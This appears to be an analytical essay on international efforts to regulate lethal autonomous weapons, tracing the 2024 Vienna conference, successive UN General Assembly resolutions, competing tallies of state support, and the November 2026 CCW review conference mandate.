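In its own submission, the United States said that the laws of war already provide the "applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations", and that states should spell out how those rules apply to autonomous weapons. Speaking for Norway, an American ally, state secretary Eivind Vad Petersson agreed in Vienna that existing law covers these weapons and that states need to clarify how. Unlike the United States, Norway wanted them to do so in a binding instrument. It also wanted to ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control.

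Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology, called the Geneva talks a "dead end" and wanted the General Assembly to negotiate a treaty. He said a treaty would not stop a country from developing defences against autonomous weapons. He also said states could begin negotiating without a precise definition, since the treaty on biological weapons does not contain one. His point about definitions was partly a reply to the British government, which had argued that defining autonomous weapons would be "a gift to our adversaries".

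The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, disagreed with Aguirre about the Geneva talks. In his *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, he praised the regional meetings and hoped that they and the Vienna conference would "boost and stimulate" his group's work. He noted that the important actors took part in Geneva, and that the group now had a more ambitious mandate, to be completed preferably before the end of 2025. "We can't work miracles," he said, but he believed in tangible progress.

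His account of the group's March session, however, showed that much remained unsettled. Some delegations insisted on a precise definition of the weapons, others wanted only a general description, and a few thought they needed neither. They also disagreed about whether existing law was sufficient. Minor told the same conference that there was "a broad shared understanding" of what autonomous weapons are. She was probably right about the states that want a treaty, but In den Bosch also had to deal with states that do not, for which the lack of an agreed definition is a reason, or an excuse, to prolong the talks.

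### The chair's summary

Kmentt read out a chair's summary at the end of the conference, and Austria did not ask the conference to adopt a communiqué. The provisional programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), had described the summary as an outline of the main points that speakers made. Like the regional communiqués, it has no legal force, but no government could block it or demand changes.

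The summary states that "human control must prevail in the use of force" and that delegating decisions over life and death to machines "profoundly challenges our global social contract". It also warns that autonomous weapons could lower the political threshold for using force, and that machines reacting to one another could escalate a conflict. It finds "strong convergence" that future rules should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law or are "ethically unacceptable", and regulate the others.

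That formula leaves room for disagreement about weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* quotes the summary as calling the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue", while Article 36 gives the wording as "the most pressing". Neither version proposes a ban, and a government could accept either without counting such weapons as "ethically unacceptable". Austria's own submission takes a stronger but still qualified position. It would prohibit systems that target people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", whereas the coalition holds that all systems that target people do so.

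The political core of the text is a promise to work "with urgency and with all interested stakeholders for an international legal instrument". The promise includes no deadline or forum and, unlike the Belén and Freetown communiqués, does not mention negotiations. The summary's phrase "our strong commitment" also leaves it unclear at first whose promise it is. Attendance committed nobody to it, and the United States, Russia and China all attended, but Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* attributed it to "the group", as though everyone present had agreed. Since attending did not signal agreement, the high turnout does not demonstrate the "growing consensus" for binding rules that the coalition claimed.

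To give the summary some backing, Austria invited the attending states to associate themselves with its key points. It also sent the summary to Guterres for his report. By the time of the coalition's annual report for the year to March 2025, 40 states had endorsed the summary. They include New Zealand, which announced its endorsement in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

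The forty states that endorsed the summary were a little over a quarter of those that attended, and far fewer than the 110 or more that, according to Article 36, had by then spoken in favour of a binding instrument. Endorsing the summary required very little of a government. Some treaty supporters may have disliked parts of Austria's wording, which they had no chance to negotiate, and others may have seen no need to sign a second text after a regional communiqué.

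## How van Rooijen and the coalition used the meetings

The chair's summary that Austria sent to Guterres added to a process that had begun in the General Assembly the previous autumn. Each year the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. On 1 November 2023 the committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

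States used the resolution to ask Guterres for a report on governments' views and to put the subject on the next year's agenda. Stop Killer Robots acknowledged in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) that they did not call for negotiations. Austria's co-sponsors included Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, which all hosted regional meetings on the weapons and also co-sponsored the 2024 and 2025 resolutions. Sierra Leone signed up five months before the Freetown conference, so the meetings did not necessarily lead these states to co-sponsor. More likely, a small group of committed governments was working through the regional meetings and the General Assembly at the same time.

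### The 2024 report and the second resolution

Guterres published his report on 6 August 2024. *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) says the report summarises the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations and repeats his call for a treaty by 2026. The coalition analysed 58 submissions from states or groups of states and found that 47 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. This category is broader than support for a treaty, because a government can favour regulation through national policy or a political declaration. The coalition listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as either opposing a treaty or undecided.

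Within weeks the coalition was using the report in Geneva. In a statement to the expert group that August, Stop Killer Robots (2024) said that "political will is growing" and cited the regional conferences and Vienna as evidence. But this evidence overlaps, because a government that joined a regional communiqué, went to Vienna and wrote to Guterres could be counted three times without having changed its policy. The expert group agreed on very little at that session, and many delegations began to talk about taking the subject to the General Assembly.

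The First Committee adopted a second resolution on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the increase to five states, including Botswana and Grenada, so the increase probably reflects attendance more than changes of position.

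This resolution set up two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member. The coalition had wanted a mandate to negotiate. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (Stop Killer Robots, 2024), it blamed "a small number of highly-militarised states" for weakening the text and called for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". Later that month, Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained to the CCW parties that these states had kept formal work on an instrument inside the CCW for the time being.

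### New York, May 2025

The consultations opened on 12 May 2025. Ninety-six states attended, a third fewer than in Vienna, although nearly every government has a diplomatic mission in New York.

In a statement that day, Stop Killer Robots (2025) credited the regional meetings with building momentum, deepening understanding and "expanding participation beyond the traditional arms control fora". It praised the Latin American and Caribbean, CARICOM and ECOWAS declarations, and said Vienna had shown "strong political will". In the coalition's view, these efforts had helped move the subject out of Geneva and "into the broader international arena where it belongs".

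The claim about participation is the easiest to verify, because Caribbean states with no seat in the CCW took part in Belén and Kiribati spoke in Vienna. The move out of Geneva was only partial, because governments could now discuss ethics, policing and human rights in New York but had not authorised anyone there to draft a treaty.

The coalition asked states to meet again under the General Assembly and to pass a resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that many governments at the consultations called for a treaty. But the next resolution provided for no further consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

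| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report from Guterres on governments' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Two days of consultations in New York |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | The CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

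Support stayed roughly level while the requests became stronger, which is some evidence that governments' positions had become firmer. However, the last two resolutions sent the matter back to the CCW. The five opponents in 2026 were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Computer Weekly notes that General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the five could still block a mandate in Geneva despite losing the vote.

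### Van Rooijen's case for a treaty

Van Rooijen gave a separate speech on 12 May 2025, mainly on behalf of others. Her task in the UN programme was to summarise 29 submissions to Guterres from the ICRC, regional bodies, campaigners, scientists and companies (van Rooijen, 2025, *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report*). Regional organisations feared an arms race that would take money from health care and education. Campaigners raised the accountability gap that Docherty had described in Costa Rica.

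In the speech, she presented "the time has come to negotiate and adopt a treaty" as one of five principles common to the submissions. Common Dreams' *Experts Warn Window for International Regulation on Killer Robots Is 'Rapidly Shrinking'* quoted the line as her own opinion. She does hold that opinion, but calling it common to the submissions was generous. By her own account the companies' views varied, and those she cited wanted clearer international standards, which need not mean a treaty.

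Van Rooijen's own argument begins with morality. In an interview for Stop Killer Robots, published soon after she took the job, she says that autonomous weapons cross a "fundamental ethical line" and that letting machines make life-or-death decisions would be "the end of our humanity". Her June 2025 interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, is titled *Enabling machines to make life and death decisions is morally unjustifiable*.

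She also argues from her experience of war that wars are easy to start and hard to end, and that civilians suffer most. Since she expects wars to continue, she wants the warring parties to obey international law and use weapons that are "not only responsible, but justifiable". On this view, even careful use of an autonomous weapon could be unjustifiable.

These two arguments would conflict if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Concern for civilians would then favour using the weapons, and van Rooijen would have to explain why keeping the decision in human hands justified the additional deaths. She concludes that states need a legally binding instrument and should start negotiating it as soon as possible.

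### The objection that existing law is enough

The United States would largely leave each state to control its own weapons in line with the laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Both the United States and Russia have said they prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

This position is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit. A treaty that only repeated the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons would add little, while one that went further would prohibit weapons that armed forces could use lawfully, possibly including some that would spare civilians.

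The best reply is that a treaty could add specific limits to the laws of war. Those laws require a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful, but they do not specify how long, or over how large an area, a weapon may search for targets before that judgement becomes meaningless. States could agree on such limits without banning the weapon itself, and a court could then apply them when deciding whether a commander was responsible for a strike.

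The reply does less to support the coalition's proposed ban on weapons that target people. That ban has to rest on van Rooijen's moral argument or on the ICRC's doubts about sensors. In the submission that van Rooijen summarised, Amnesty International argued that police use of such weapons would be inherently unlawful, because the rules on police force depend on human judgement. An opponent could answer that a treaty is not needed to ban what is already illegal, but not all governments have accepted Amnesty's interpretation, and a treaty would settle the question for those that joined.

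### How many states support a treaty

The published figures do not all measure the same thing. They went from over 110 states in April 2024 to more than 120 in May 2025 and 130 in August 2026, then down to 98 at the review conference that November.

The figure of 130 is a running total of every state that has expressed general support for a binding instrument since the coalition's research team began monitoring, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A state does not have to belong to the CCW or repeat its support each year to be counted. The two earlier figures appear to be totals of the same kind, although the coalition has described them inconsistently. In October 2024 Stop Killer Robots (2024) said that more than 120 states had called "to launch negotiations", but in May 2025 it said only that they had affirmed the need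 for a treaty, which a government can do without being ready to negotiate one.

The figure of 98 comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a news item Stop Killer Robots posted halfway through the review conference. It seems to count only the states that backed a binding instrument at that meeting. Swissinfo, in a report that Ziegler reproduces, also says that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban. So the difference between 130 and 98 doesn't show that supporters had changed their minds.

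Automated Decision Research also keeps a narrower count, of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text the expert group was drafting. There were 46 by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, when the African Group spoke for its members in the CCW, and four more joined in September, bringing the total to 76. Seventy of these were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Some of the 76 had never explicitly supported a binding instrument, so they are not simply the most committed of the 130.

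This narrower figure was probably the best guide to what might happen in Geneva, because it measured agreement to a next step on a particular text. But under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties could block a decision.

### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Its final report describes the weapons and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The final version has no references to ethics, predictability or traceability, and no longer covers the design and development of weapons. Van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, Citizen Digital reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

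The 76 states had endorsed earlier, stronger versions of this text. Stop Killer Robots noted in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that even those versions did not address weapons that target people. The coalition was therefore asking for negotiations on a text that omitted one of the two bans it wanted, in the hope of adding that ban later.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 30 days over two years, with a draft by 2028. The coalition wanted a one-year deadline. It warned that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or with no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

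The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group, and plainly sympathises with the majority.

A clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The dispute over existing law had also reached the draft, where one sentence provided that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" that law and add new rules only "where necessary". In the text at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions,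 and by half past three both were gone. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

This is some progress, because the expert group previously only had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and states are now supposed to produce the instrument itself. But they have not decided whether it will be binding, and any one of them can prevent it from becoming a protocol.

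Officials emphasized the progress. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate, a description close to the two-part treaty model. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

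"Delaying the creation of a legally binding instrument puts civilians and humanity at risk," van Rooijen said in response, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). She pointed out that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already on the battlefield. That phrase also includes programs that recommend targets to human officers. The coalition accepts that its treaty would not cover those programs, so a faster negotiation would have addressed only part of the danger she described.

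The coalition called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". The standard it had set in October implied that states should reject such a mandate. But the expert group's old mandate ended in 2026, and without a new one the CCW would have had no agreed work on autonomous weapons.

### Whether to leave the CCW

Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". Van Rooijen does not go that far in her quoted remarks. In August the coalition had told governments that the choice of forum was "less important than starting the process itself". Minor, who spoke for Article 36 in Vienna and is now the coalition's head of policy, had also urged states to consider all their options for starting negotiations.

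One option would stay within the CCW but avoid its veto at the first stage. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General then asks the others for their views. If a majority agree, which currently means at least 65 parties, he must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. On paper the 70 parties that were ready to negotiate would be enough. But many of them were among the 47 countries that Brazil spoke for in September 2026, which were "determined to work with all delegations towards a consensus outcome", and some of these might refuse to outvote Russia and the United States. Even if a majority called the conference, states could still dispute whether it could adopt a protocol by vote.

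The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as Article 36 and others have long urged. The resolution that received 163 votes in October 2026 asked the CCW to negotiate, so that vote does not show that the Assembly would open negotiations itself. A group of willing states could also draft a treaty on its own, as others did for landmines.

The case for leaving the CCW is that it has had more than a decade to act and has not adopted a protocol on any weapon since 2003. Before the conference, Belgium, one of the seven states behind the October proposal, warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the convention. Those who want to stay can answer that only the CCW process includes the United States and Russia, and that it now has a task and an end date. Cautious governments such as Italy, which joined the October call for a strict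 mandate but had defended the CCW in Vienna, have a reason to wait until 2028. An open collapse in Geneva would have made them easier to persuade to leave.
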